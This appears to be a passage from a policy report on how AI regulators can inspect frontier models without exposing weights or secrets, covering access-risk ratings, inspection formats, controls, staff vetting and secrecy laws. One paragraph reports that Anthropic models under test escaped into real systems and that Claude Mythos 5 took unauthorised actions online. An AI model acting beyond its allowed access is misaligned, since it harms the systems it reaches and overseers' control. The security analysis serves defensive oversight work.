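Hurel and colleagues tried to rate these dangers systematically in an Access–Risk Matrix. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Experts then reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

The matrix rates a danger as high if the type of access is a main route to it and the attack would be much harder without that access. Medium means the access clearly helps, and low means it contributes only indirectly. Selected ratings follow, with a dash where the matrix gives none.

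| Type of access | Theft of the model | Building a similar model | Tampering | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
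| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues judge the ability to change a model to be the most dangerous type of access overall. They also rate it high-risk for bypassing safeguards and for using a model to cause harm, two columns omitted here. They rate even asking a model questions as high-risk for bypassing safeguards, since that is how people find ways around them.

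The paper puts test data and results among the least risky types of access, but test results still rate high for accidental exposure, and a testing institute produces and stores them in bulk. Its matrix also has no row for reports on weaknesses in a developer's own security, which may be the documents a regulator holds that are most useful to a spy.

Each rating describes how much a type of access helps an attacker, not how much harm would follow. A medium chance of losing the weights could matter far more than a high chance of exposing a test score, so adding up the ratings would be a mistake. The ratings rest on expert judgement, and the authors call them indicative and describe some of the threats as hypothetical. The categories aren't settled either. The text refers to six types of access in one place and seven in another, while the matrix has eight.

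The matrix excludes government regulators, which is a bigger limitation for this report. A regulator may have a legal right to stay, keep records for years and inspect several competitors, which probably makes lingering access and accidental exposure worse. The matrix also doesn't distinguish between an evaluator who works inside the company and one who logs in from home.

### Three ways to run the same inspection

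Suppose an official needs to test an unreleased model with its safeguards removed and examine its activations. They could log in remotely, work at the developer's offices, or use a copy of the weights in a government facility. All three could support the same tests, but each exposes the model to different people.

| | Remote login | Developer's premises | Copy in a government facility |
|---|---|---|---|
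| Who can reach the material | Authorised company staff, the official, and anyone who takes over the official's computer | Authorised company staff, and the official while in the building | Authorised company staff, plus government testers, system administrators and any contractors |
| What a stolen credential exposes | Everything the account can do, from anywhere, until someone cancels it | Little, if the account works only on company machines in the building | Nothing from outside if the network is isolated, but an administrator's credential used inside could expose the whole file |
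| Who keeps the logs | The developer, with test records also on the agency's systems | The developer, unless it shares them | The government |

Remote access can protect the weights quite well, because the developer decides which requests its servers will answer. The tests are less well protected, since the official's questions and the model's answers end up on the agency's network, where an intruder could read them. An intruder at the OCC read bank examiners' email in this way.

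Giving a government a copy of the weights adds to the total risk of theft because the developer still holds the original. This is true even though the government's copy could be kept in a building far harder to break into than the developer's offices. If a developer and three governments each held the weights, and each had an independent 2% chance of having them stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. These figures are invented, but the total risk would rise with any others too, as long as each copy had some chance of being stolen.

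Testers can also lose control of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models, being tested without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems. They reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate incident at the British AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took several unauthorised actions online. Neither account describes a theft, but an institute that runs its own tests needs to contain the model as well as guard against spies.

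### How outsiders reached Mythos

In April 2026, a small group of unauthorised users apparently got into Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models, through a contractor. Bloomberg reported the unauthorised access, citing a person familiar with the matter. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic had given it to a small group of companies, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

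The next day Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company said it had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. There was no report that anyone had copied the weights.

The group used Mythos for simple tasks such as building websites and avoided questions about cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. If so, the damage was probably small. But a monitoring system that looks only for dangerous questions would have missed this unauthorized use. To detect it, the system would have had to check who was using the account and from where.

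A regulator's office could be the weak point in the same way the vendor was. It would have legitimate access to the model, work on systems the developer doesn't run, and perhaps employ its own contractors. The access in this case seems to have been limited to asking the model questions, which is the shallowest kind of access, but it was still enough to defeat the purpose of a restricted release.

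### The case for working on site

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but said it was unfeasible at the time. METR's stay at Anthropic a year later showed that it could work, at least on a small scale. Charnock and colleagues argue in their paper on embedded assessments that developers can give evaluators deeper access on site because stronger controls are possible there. Most of them work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

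The argument for on-site access is that remote credentials are a weak point. Attackers often begin with a stolen password or key, and a leaked key can stay valid for months. If the stolen credential gives a detailed view of a model's internals, the thief might be able to steal the weights, remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. A developer that hosts the evaluator on site can keep the sensitive system off the internet, supply the computer, lock the room and monitor what leaves, so it can show the evaluator more than it would send over a network.

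On-site work also produces better inspections. METR described the monitoring flaw it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A developer could build a replica of its systems for remote evaluators, but it would have to update the replica constantly, and the evaluators would have trouble knowing whether it matched the real systems.

Charnock and colleagues also explain how people on the premises learn more by accident. An evaluator may overhear a conversation or notice a system that has nothing to do with the assessment. Employees may say more over lunch than they would in a formal interview, including concerns they have never raised with their managers. Some of this information would be useful to both an honest inspector and a spy.

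On-site work is therefore probably safer for model weights, which are too large to memorise and which the developer can keep on machines it controls, but probably more dangerous for training methods and unwritten know-how, which an official can remember. It also protects better against outsiders who steal a credential than against an official who already works for a foreign intelligence service. To guard against such an official, the developer has to limit what the official sees and carries away.

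### What each control stops

Several other industries already let outsiders examine secrets under tight rules. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must provide secured offices, individual workstations in a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. This arrangement makes it hard for a careless inspector to leak the bank's files. The lockable room presumably also keeps bank staff away from the inspectors' notes.

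American patent cases are a harder test of controlled access, because the two sides are often business rivals. In federal court in Northern California, a company that must show its source code can do so on its own secured computer at its lawyers' offices. The other side's reviewers can't take electronic copies away, and someone logs each inspection. A similar setup at an AI developer would suit training code, which is small enough to copy in seconds.

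**Company-managed devices** stop an official from putting secrets on a laptop that the developer can't inspect. The developer can disable the device's storage ports, block personal email and wipe the device afterwards. Using a company device also shields the developer from any malicious software on the agency's network. It won't stop someone from photographing the screen, so the official has to leave their phone outside, as visitors do at American facilities for highly classified intelligence.

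A **read-only account** prevents tampering but not theft, because a computer has to copy a file to display it. It works best with least privilege, the rule that each person gets only the access their task requires. An official checking how a company monitors its agents could see the monitoring records but not open the folder that holds the weights. The developer should also set the account to expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend this, along with searches for dormant evaluation accounts, since forgotten accounts go unmonitored.

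**Escorts** mainly help prevent officials from learning things by accident. They keep an official out of rooms unrelated to the inspection and can interrupt a conversation that strays. Representatives of the inspected state may accompany inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An escort is much less useful when the official is using a computer, unless the escort understands what is on the screen. An escort who sits in on interviews may also discourage employees from speaking freely.

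**Logs** deter an official who expects someone to read them and help investigators work out what a spy took. But the Mythos case suggests that harmless-looking use of a stolen account can be hard to distinguish from normal use.

**Screened notes** limit what an official can carry away in writing. An official who took out ten pages a day, at 2,000 characters a page, would remove about 20 kilobytes daily. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take 50 million working days to remove and a 100-megabyte code base about 20 years, but a ten-page account of the company's security weaknesses would take one day. Someone therefore has to read the notes for their content, with enough expertise to recognise a training trick described in one sentence.

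With **two-person approval**, no one can release sensitive material alone. The January paper recommends a similar measure, separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one controls all of it. If one person in 100 would approve a theft, and the two approvers decide independently, two-person approval would fail for one pair in 10,000. But if the second person approves half of all requests without reading them, it would fail for about one pair in 200. An approver from the agency and one from the developer would be less likely than two teammates to share a boss, a habit or a recruiter.

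**Secure computing** can remove the official's need to see the material. The official writes a test, the developer checks that it won't leak anything, and a secure enclave runs it on the weights. The enclave is a protected part of the computer that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the machine and can prove which program it ran. Only the agreed result comes out. A score between 0% and 100%, given to two decimal places, carries at most about 14 bits. A million such scores would come to less than 2 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a 1-terabyte model.

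These methods aren't ready to replace inspectors. Charnock and colleagues say the methods need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate, and that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. The methods suit questions that an overseer can write down in advance, but METR could not have written a test for the monitoring flaw at Anthropic before it knew how the monitoring worked.

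### Can developers use the controls to steer an inspection?

A developer that chooses an inspector's laptop, escort and data can influence what the inspector finds. It could cite security to refuse access to a system that might reveal problems, or delay a request until the inspection is nearly over. It could also provide a cleaned-up extract instead of the original records. This could happen without bad intentions, because the company's security staff have strong reasons to refuse requests and little reason to help an inspector find faults.

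The inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outsiders can depend on the developer. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They had to ask OpenAI how it had put together the data they were analysing, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts because the first had gaps. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, but it could have refused.

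Charnock and colleagues accept much of this objection. They warn that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, and that tight rules could stop evaluators from following up on unexpected findings. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refused a request for more access would have to give the evaluator a specific reason.

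It is probably best to give the developer more say over what leaves the building than over what the inspector looks at. As the GovAI paper points out, a ban on taking copies off site can make a developer more willing to grant broad access inside. An inspector could then read the live records instead of a prepared extract, choose which employees to interview and follow unexpected leads, while the developer screened outgoing files. The law could set this division for a regulator, so that the regulator didn't have to persuade the company each time.

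Disputes would still arise over what is too sensitive for inspectors to see or take away. In patent cases, a judge can settle such disputes. An AI regulator would need a similar decision-maker, such as a cleared official outside the inspection team who could rule within a day or two. In the meantime, a neutral custodian could hold any disputed notes so that the developer couldn't destroy them and the inspector couldn't take them home.

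Logs of what inspectors read need a similar compromise. A sensible arrangement would give the developer and the agency a tamper-proof copy each, but restrict the developer's to a small security team. That team could act at once on signs of bulk copying, but would be barred from telling managers what the inspector had been reading, because managers could guess what the regulator suspects from the files an inspector keeps returning to. The developer needs its own copy because a corrupt official may have friends among the agency staff who check the logs, and the developer might otherwise never learn that its secrets had been stolen.

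## How are regulators vetted and cleared?

Controls at a developer's offices limit what a dishonest official can take, and governments also vet officials to keep dishonest people out of these posts. How thoroughly they vet varies greatly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigates its resident inspectors as closely as it investigates people with access to Top Secret material. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire some testers after little more than identity and criminal record checks. CAISI and the EU's AI Office have said little publicly about how they clear their staff.

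A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak would do.

### From application form to decision

If a testing post at an American agency requires a Top Secret clearance, a machine-learning engineer can't apply for the clearance alone. In RAND's outline of the process, the agency first makes the engineer a conditional job offer and sponsors the application.

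The engineer then fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. Lying on it is a crime. The engineer also gives fingerprints. The government is introducing a simpler form, but it collected only about 300 of them between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

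The agency can let the engineer start unclassified work after a preliminary check of the form, fingerprints and a few databases. About 80% of new staff start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data.

The full investigation follows. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of these investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). For a Top Secret clearance, investigators check records and interview the applicant and people such as colleagues, neighbours and former spouses.

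Adjudicators, who are usually officials at the hiring agency, then decide whether to grant the clearance. They apply national guidelines with 13 headings, including allegiance, foreign influence, finances, drug use and personal conduct. They weigh the person's whole history rather than adding up points, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

Debt worries adjudicators less if it came from a divorce or a lost job and the applicant is paying it off. Their main concern with foreign ties is that the applicant could be pressured, for example by a threat to a parent abroad, so the country matters a great deal. Hiding an old offence on the form can hurt an application more than the offence itself, because it suggests that the applicant will lie to the government and gives a blackmailer something to use.

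Applicants from AI developers are probably less likely than most to be in debt and more likely to have foreign ties. An ordinary researcher may have co-authors in Beijing and a former flatmate in Paris, and may travel to Singapore every year for a conference. None of this disqualifies an applicant, but investigators have to look into it.

### How long it takes

The council's latest figures cover April to June 2026. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported the contractor figures in September 2026.

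| Measure | Secret or similar | Top Secret or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check before starting work | 11 days | 24 days |
| Background investigation, average of all cases | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases (projected) | 82 days | 146 days |
| Whole process for contractors, average of all cases | 197 days | 243 days |

The government wants to cut the whole clearance process to 40 days for Secret and 75 for Top Secret. For contractors, the investigation in an average Top Secret case now takes 97 days and the decision 126. Staff of a private evaluator such as METR would probably have to go through the contractor process if the government wanted to share classified threat information with them.

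These figures may be unreliable. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it examined from 2024 were inaccurate, a third by 20% or more, and that much of what agencies reported from 2020 to 2024 understated the delays. The agencies have since changed their method, but the council's main report and supplement for the same quarter give different times for the fastest 90% of high-level investigations, 67 days and 60 days respectively.

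On any of these figures, an agency needs to clear its testers before an unreleased model arrives. The American pre-release review lasts at most 30 days, so a tester who began it without a clearance would almost certainly not get one before it ended. A CAISI tester on a four-year appointment who waited 146 days for a clearance would be unable to do classified work for a tenth of that time.

### Keeping a clearance and losing it

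The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. DCSA stopped offering most of these reinvestigations in June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, which uses automated checks between investigations to look for things such as arrests and debts.

Cleared staff must also report certain changes in their own lives and finances. The NRC (2022) directive on personnel security gives them five days to report an arrest, a marriage, a foreign bank account or a continuing association with a foreign national, among other things. They must report any debt more than 120 days overdue and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. An official who kept shares from a previous job at an AI developer might therefore have to report selling them. Staff must also report colleagues who show unexplained wealth or break security rules.

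If a serious concern arises, the agency can suspend the clearance while it investigates. If it decides to revoke the clearance, it normally has to explain why and let the person respond. The NRC's procedures allow for a hearing. After that, the person can expect very little help from the courts, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the executive branch decides who deserves access to secrets. An official whose post requires a clearance usually loses the job if the clearance is revoked.

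### What Britain asks of its AI testers

Britain has one basic employment check and several levels of national security vetting above it. The residence figures in this table are the usual minimums given on AISI's *Careers* page.

| Level | Main purpose | Main checks | Years of UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Government employment | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | Not stated |
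| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work close to people or places at risk of terrorist attack | Adds a security questionnaire and MI5 records | 2 |
| Security Check | Regular access to SECRET material | Adds credit and financial records | 2 |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Adds a detailed financial review and interviews with the applicant and people who know them | 10 |

Not every post at the institute requires national security vetting. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advertisement for research scientists and engineers, requires only the baseline check, with a "strong preference" for people eligible for the Counter-Terrorist Check. But AISI's *Research Scientist* advertisement, for a chemical and biological research post, required applicants to hold or obtain Developed Vetting and keep it.

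The Counter-Terrorist Check is an odd choice for people who handle unreleased models. It mainly screens for links to terrorism and doesn't include a credit check, so a tester with large gambling debts could pass it. The Security Check would catch more of the problems that a foreign intelligence service might exploit, and AISI says it usually doesn't require a longer period of residence. AISI may well require the Security Check for its most sensitive testing, but it hasn't published a breakdown of its staff by clearance level.

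### What is public about CAISI and the AI Office

CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, so some of the testers must hold clearances. NIST hasn't said how many, or at what level. Specialists lent by the security agencies probably already have clearances, but engineers hired from universities probably don't. Khan found that OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing needs clearances that don't yet exist, which suggests that too few testers are cleared for a larger programme.

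The European Union relies on its member states for background investigations. Under the European Commission's security rules, staff need a clearance to see EU information classified as confidential or above, and a member state's security authority vets them, normally that of their country of citizenship. Different services could therefore vet a Dutch and a Greek official who do the same job at the AI Office. The office has published no general requirement for its staff to hold a clearance, and its power to request source code doesn't depend on its staff having one.

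### Why a clearance doesn't fit model weights

Clearance rules protect classified information, but model weights and training code are normally private property. The American executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A developer can therefore lawfully show its weights to an official who has no clearance, and even a Top Secret clearance doesn't give an official the right to see them. It isn't clear whether the government would be considered to control a copy lent to it for a test.

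Classification can also hinder oversight. If testers write questions based on secret intelligence, the questions and perhaps the model's answers will be classified. The developer's engineers, most of whom probably have no clearance, might then be unable to read the evidence that their model is dangerous.

A government can investigate the people who see a model's weights without classifying the weights. American agencies already designate some jobs as "public trust" positions, where an official could do serious damage without handling classified information. According to GAO, the new vetting system puts high-risk public trust posts in the same investigative tier as Top Secret posts. CAISI could request that level of investigation for anyone who works with a model's internals.

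Vetting after hiring is one weakness. Continuous vetting already covers the cleared workforce, but by June 2026 it covered only 54% of people in public trust positions that don't involve national security, according to the Performance Accountability Council. An AI regulator would need to make sure its own people were enrolled.

### The nuclear regulator's model

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the fullest public example of a civilian regulator whose employees need security clearances. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to investigate its employees, whether or not they handle secrets. Every employee must have a clearance or a temporary waiver. The NRC uses its own names for the clearance levels.

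| Clearance | Who needs it | Investigation | Years of US residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Commissioners, and staff who see the most sensitive nuclear or national security secrets | Fullest | 10 |
| L(H) | Resident inspectors, and staff whose computer access could cause grave damage | Fullest | 10 |
| L | All other staff | Less extensive | 7 |

The L(H) level is the most useful idea here for AI. The NRC gives resident inspectors the fullest investigation because of what their job allows them to do, even if they never read a Top Secret document. An official who could read a model's weights or alter a model would be in a similar position, as would an administrator of the regulator's own computers, a role the NRC's rules also cover.

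A nuclear plant has to check the background of anyone who walks around its protected areas unescorted. For federal inspectors, the government's investigation takes the place of the plant's own. According to NRC's *Unescorted Access at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants, Selected Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2023), the commission keeps a list of approved people with their badge numbers, clearance levels and training expiration dates. Plants can read the list, and the commission emails them when it removes somebody. An inspector whose training has lapsed needs an escort.

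A plant can't turn away an inspector because it distrusts them or dislikes their findings. If it reasonably believes that an inspector is drunk or otherwise unfit for duty, it must escort the inspector and tell the commission at once. It can report other concerns about an inspector's behaviour to the commission's regional managers or to the inspector general.

An AI developer would probably want a stronger right to object, since an inspector could steal the weights in a single visit. It might know, for example, that an inspector's brother works for a competitor. But an open-ended veto would let the developer choose its own inspectors, so the outside official who settles disputes over an inspector's notes could also rule on specific objections. The inspector would have no access to the weights until the official ruled.

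Copying the NRC's rules exactly would leave two gaps. New employees usually start work on a waiver before their full investigation ends, and the waiver can also let them enter plants unescorted in the meantime. This is tolerable at a reactor with guards and alarms, but an AI regulator shouldn't let anyone near model weights before the investigation is finished. The commission also shares its access list, a spreadsheet, with many companies through commercial file-sharing software. A list of everyone cleared to enter AI developers would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

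### What citizenship rules do to recruitment

The NRC, like other federal agencies, normally clears only American citizens. An applicant who has spent a year or more overseas during the residence period, other than for formal education, can't start work on a waiver. A citizen who had worked at Google DeepMind in London for two years would therefore have to wait for the full investigation, which might be hard to complete.

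These rules exclude a large part of the AI workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 37% had taken their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Degrees are only a rough guide to citizenship, and many have since become American citizens. But a naturalised engineer with parents in China may still face a long inquiry into foreign influence.

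There are decent reasons for the rules. Investigators can't interview an applicant's neighbours in a hostile country or trust its police records. A foreign government can pressure an applicant through relatives who live there, as Chinese officials allegedly did with the Federal Reserve employee they detained in Shanghai. A foreign citizen may also find it easier to flee to a country that won't send them back.

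The security benefit of citizenship rules is hard to estimate. Most of the spies American agencies have caught among their own staff were citizens, but this is to be expected because the agencies rarely clear anyone else. A citizens-only rule at an AI regulator would also protect secrets that a developer's foreign employees may already see every day.

The NRC can make an exception and give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to a particular project if there are compelling reasons and the person has lived in the United States for the previous ten years. That person may see only what the US government could release to their own country, so a Canadian could see more than a Chinese citizen could.

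Britain is more flexible. AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Some jobs have stricter rules, such as the chemical and biological post, where Developed Vetting largely limited applications to British nationals. Other employers working on sensitive technology also ask about nationality. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, requires applicants for a post needing Developed Vetting to state their nationality at birth as well as their current one. One such post offered a two-year contract at £45,505 to £51,465, according to the institute, so clearance can be a further obstacle where pay is already low.

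Setting vetting requirements job by job seems better for an AI testing institute than applying one rule to all staff. A foreign specialist could design tests, or study a model through a restricted account, without seeing reports on a developer's security. This works only if managers keep that work separate from the security reports, which is harder in a small office.

### How well does vetting catch spies?

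Nobody can properly measure how well vetting prevents espionage, because no espionage case follows when vetting turns away or deters someone who would have become a spy. The public record therefore mostly shows the cases where vetting failed.

Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency hired her as an analyst in 1985. She spied out of political conviction and took almost no money, so a check of her finances would have found nothing wrong. She passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, but she satisfied the security officer who interviewed her. The FBI arrested her in 2001.

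Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years before he offered secrets to the Soviet Union, so his original background investigation couldn't have detected any spying. He then passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. He also paid $540,000 in cash for a house. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth in 1989, but the CIA was slow to investigate and took years to identify him as a spy.

Continuous vetting should do better against someone like Ames, but only if the money shows up in the records it searches. The Defense Department said in 2021 that it had enrolled its whole cleared workforce in continuous vetting. Between 2022 and 2024, Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance, received about $42,000 for selling military documents to someone he believed lived in Hong Kong. The money came in at least 14 payments of roughly $3,000 each. Payments of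 that size resemble ordinary income from a side job, and most are probably too small to attract attention on their own.

The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts from the system in one quarter and took 13 days on average to review them, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. It rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or about 10,000 alerts, as high. The figures don't show how many alerts led to a lost clearance, or whether any exposed a spy.

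The government's backlog of alerts that needed further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. An AI regulator with 50 staff would have few alerts, so it could suspend an official's access to model weights on the day of a serious alert and restore it if the matter proved harmless. Waiting 13 days would be too long, since someone could copy the weights sooner unless the developer limited outgoing data very tightly.

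Vetting also stops when a person leaves. Charles Eccleston must have held a clearance or a waiver while he worked at the NRC, but the commission had no reason to check his finances or contacts after it dismissed him.

### Polygraphs

Some American intelligence agencies add a polygraph to the background investigation. The machine records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks about things such as contact with foreign spies. Fear or embarrassment can affect these readings, just as lying can.

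In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Academies reviewed the research for the Department of Energy, which wanted to test staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The review found that polygraphs distinguished lies from truth much better than chance, though far from perfectly, when examiners asked about a specific event, such as a theft. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know whether anything has happened. The Academies concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to justify relying on them to screen employees.

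Their best-known example imagines 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy better than most of the research supported.

| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Honest employees who fail |
|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 |
| To accuse few honest people | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail, and only eight of them, or about one in 200, are spies. With the second, most of the spies pass. This problem arises because spies are rare, so it would remain even with a considerably better machine.

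If a regulator had 50 honest testers, about eight would fail under the first setting. The regulator would then have to investigate or dismiss a sixth of its technical staff, in a field where it already struggles to hire. Nearly all would pass under the second setting, but the regulator would learn very little from a pass.

Defenders of the polygraph point out that people confess things to an examiner that they left off the form, and that the prospect of a test may discourage spies from applying. The Academies accepted that both effects are possible but found little research on their size. The prospect of a test evidently did not deter Montes or Ames. Passing a test can also be dangerous if it persuades managers to ignore a colleague's warning. For an AI regulator, the time would probably be better spent interviewing referees and reading access logs.

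### The 2015 theft of personnel records

Vetting also requires the government to collect a lot of compromising information about the people it investigates. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most federal background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen much of it.

In June OPM reported the theft of personnel records on about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. In July it added background investigation records on 21.5 million people: 19.7 million who had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million others, mostly applicants' spouses and partners. Some people appeared in both sets of records, so the total was about 22.1 million. In September OPM raised its count of stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

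According to a 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House oversight committee, OPM learned in March 2014 that an intruder was in its network. It watched the intruder for two months before forcing them out, but by then a second intruder had got in using the login of a contractor that carried out background investigations. The hackers copied the investigation files that summer, the personnel records in December and the fingerprints in March 2015. OPM discovered the thefts only in April. The staff thought that requiring a second proof of identity at login, as OPM's auditors had long urged, could have prevented much of the damage.

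James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect. China denied responsibility and later said it had arrested criminal hackers for the theft. The American government has not published its evidence.

If Chinese intelligence took the files, it obtained applicants' answers on Standard Form 86 and some investigators' interview notes. It could search them for cleared people with debts, relatives in China or an affair they had admitted only to the government. A recruiter would normally need months to learn as much about one person. Applicants admit to such things partly so that nobody can blackmail them, but a spy who has read the file can still threaten to tell their family.

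Because the CIA vetted its own staff separately, a foreign service could also look for possible CIA officers by checking which diplomats at an American embassy were missing from OPM's files. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from Beijing as a precaution. There is no confirmed public case of a foreign service using the stolen files to recruit someone, though neither side would have much reason to reveal one.

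AI regulators would be easy to find in such a database, because the files list each person's employer and position. A thief could pick out the few dozen people who test frontier models, then read about their debts and families. DCSA took over most background investigations in 2019 and is now merging the government's vetting records into one "Low Side Repository", according to the Performance Accountability Council. "Low side" means an unclassified network. A single system may be easier to defend than several old ones, but an intruder could find everyone's records in one place.

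## What secrecy rules bind regulators, and what do they cost?

An American official who gave a frontier developer's model weights to a foreign government could go to prison for up to 15 years. If the same official posted the weights online, the law that most clearly applies has a maximum sentence of one year. Neither American nor British law has an offence specific to model weights, so prosecutors would have to rely on laws on trade secrets, government property and national defence.

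Secrecy also has costs, because a rule that protects a developer's methods can hide its failures, or the regulator's.

### The main rules

| Rule | What it covers | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | Business secrets learned through official work | Federal officials | 1 year in prison and loss of the job |
| US Economic Espionage Act | Trade secrets | Anyone | 15 years if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government, otherwise 10 |
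| US bank supervision rules | Examination reports and related documents | Examiners, former examiners, banks and their staff | 10 years, if prosecuted as theft of government property |
| Safeguards Information (US) | Unclassified details of nuclear plants' security | Anyone who receives it | 2 years, or 20 with intent to help a foreign nation |
| Restricted Data (US) | Nuclear weapon design and the production and use of nuclear material | Anyone | Life, with intent to help a foreign nation |
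| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Damaging disclosures about defence, intelligence, foreign relations and crime | Officials and government contractors | 2 years |
| UK National Security Act 2023 | Trade secrets taken for a foreign power | Anyone | 14 years |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Confidential information obtained under the Act, including source code | The Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act | None in the article |
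| Chemical Weapons Convention, confidentiality annex | Information from declarations and inspections | Staff of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate | Discipline, and loss of immunity from prosecution |

The US Trade Secrets Act applies to someone "being an officer or employee" of the government, so it may not cover a tester who reveals secrets after leaving CAISI. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the Act gives companies no right to sue, so a developer can't use it to sue a leaker. A company can, however, ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its secrets.

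Bank regulators treat examination reports as government property, including the copies in a bank's own files. This lets them punish those who receive leaked reports as well as those who leak them. In 2014 Rohit Bansal, who had left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and got probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

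Safeguards Information includes guard plans and the location of alarms at a nuclear plant. A person needs a background check and a reason to see it, but not a security clearance. The rules for Restricted Data are much stricter. It is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private physicist who has never worked for the government.

Britain's National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts on spying, while the Official Secrets Act 1989 still covers leaks. The 1989 Act has no public interest defence, and a developer's model weights don't fit neatly into any of its categories of protected information. A tester who published instructions for making a weapon might fall under the crime category, which covers disclosures that help someone commit an offence.

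Article 78 requires EU officials to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The penalties are in the EU's staff rules, which allow dismissal and pension cuts. Any criminal case would depend on a member state's law, and the Commission might first have to lift the official's immunity.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Under the annex, the organisation isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a chemical company whose secrets they leaked would have no claim against it. AI developers would probably resist similar terms, given what their model weights cost to produce.

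### What would happen to an official who leaked weights today?

If a CAISI tester sold weights or training code to a foreign intelligence service, the Economic Espionage Act would fit the crime well. The weights and code both count as trade secrets if the developer took reasonable steps to protect them. The Act also covers a training method that the tester passed on from memory. Prosecutors would have to prove that the tester intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury in John Rogers's case acquitted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage.

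A public leak is harder to prosecute because the ten-year version of the offence requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. A tester who published the weights because they believed AI should be free to all might lack that intent, though prosecutors could reply that companies would obviously profit from downloading them.

Other laws might fill the gap, but each has a problem:

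- The law against stealing government property probably covers a regulator's own test reports. It is less clear that it covers weights, which belong to the developer even if the government has a copy.
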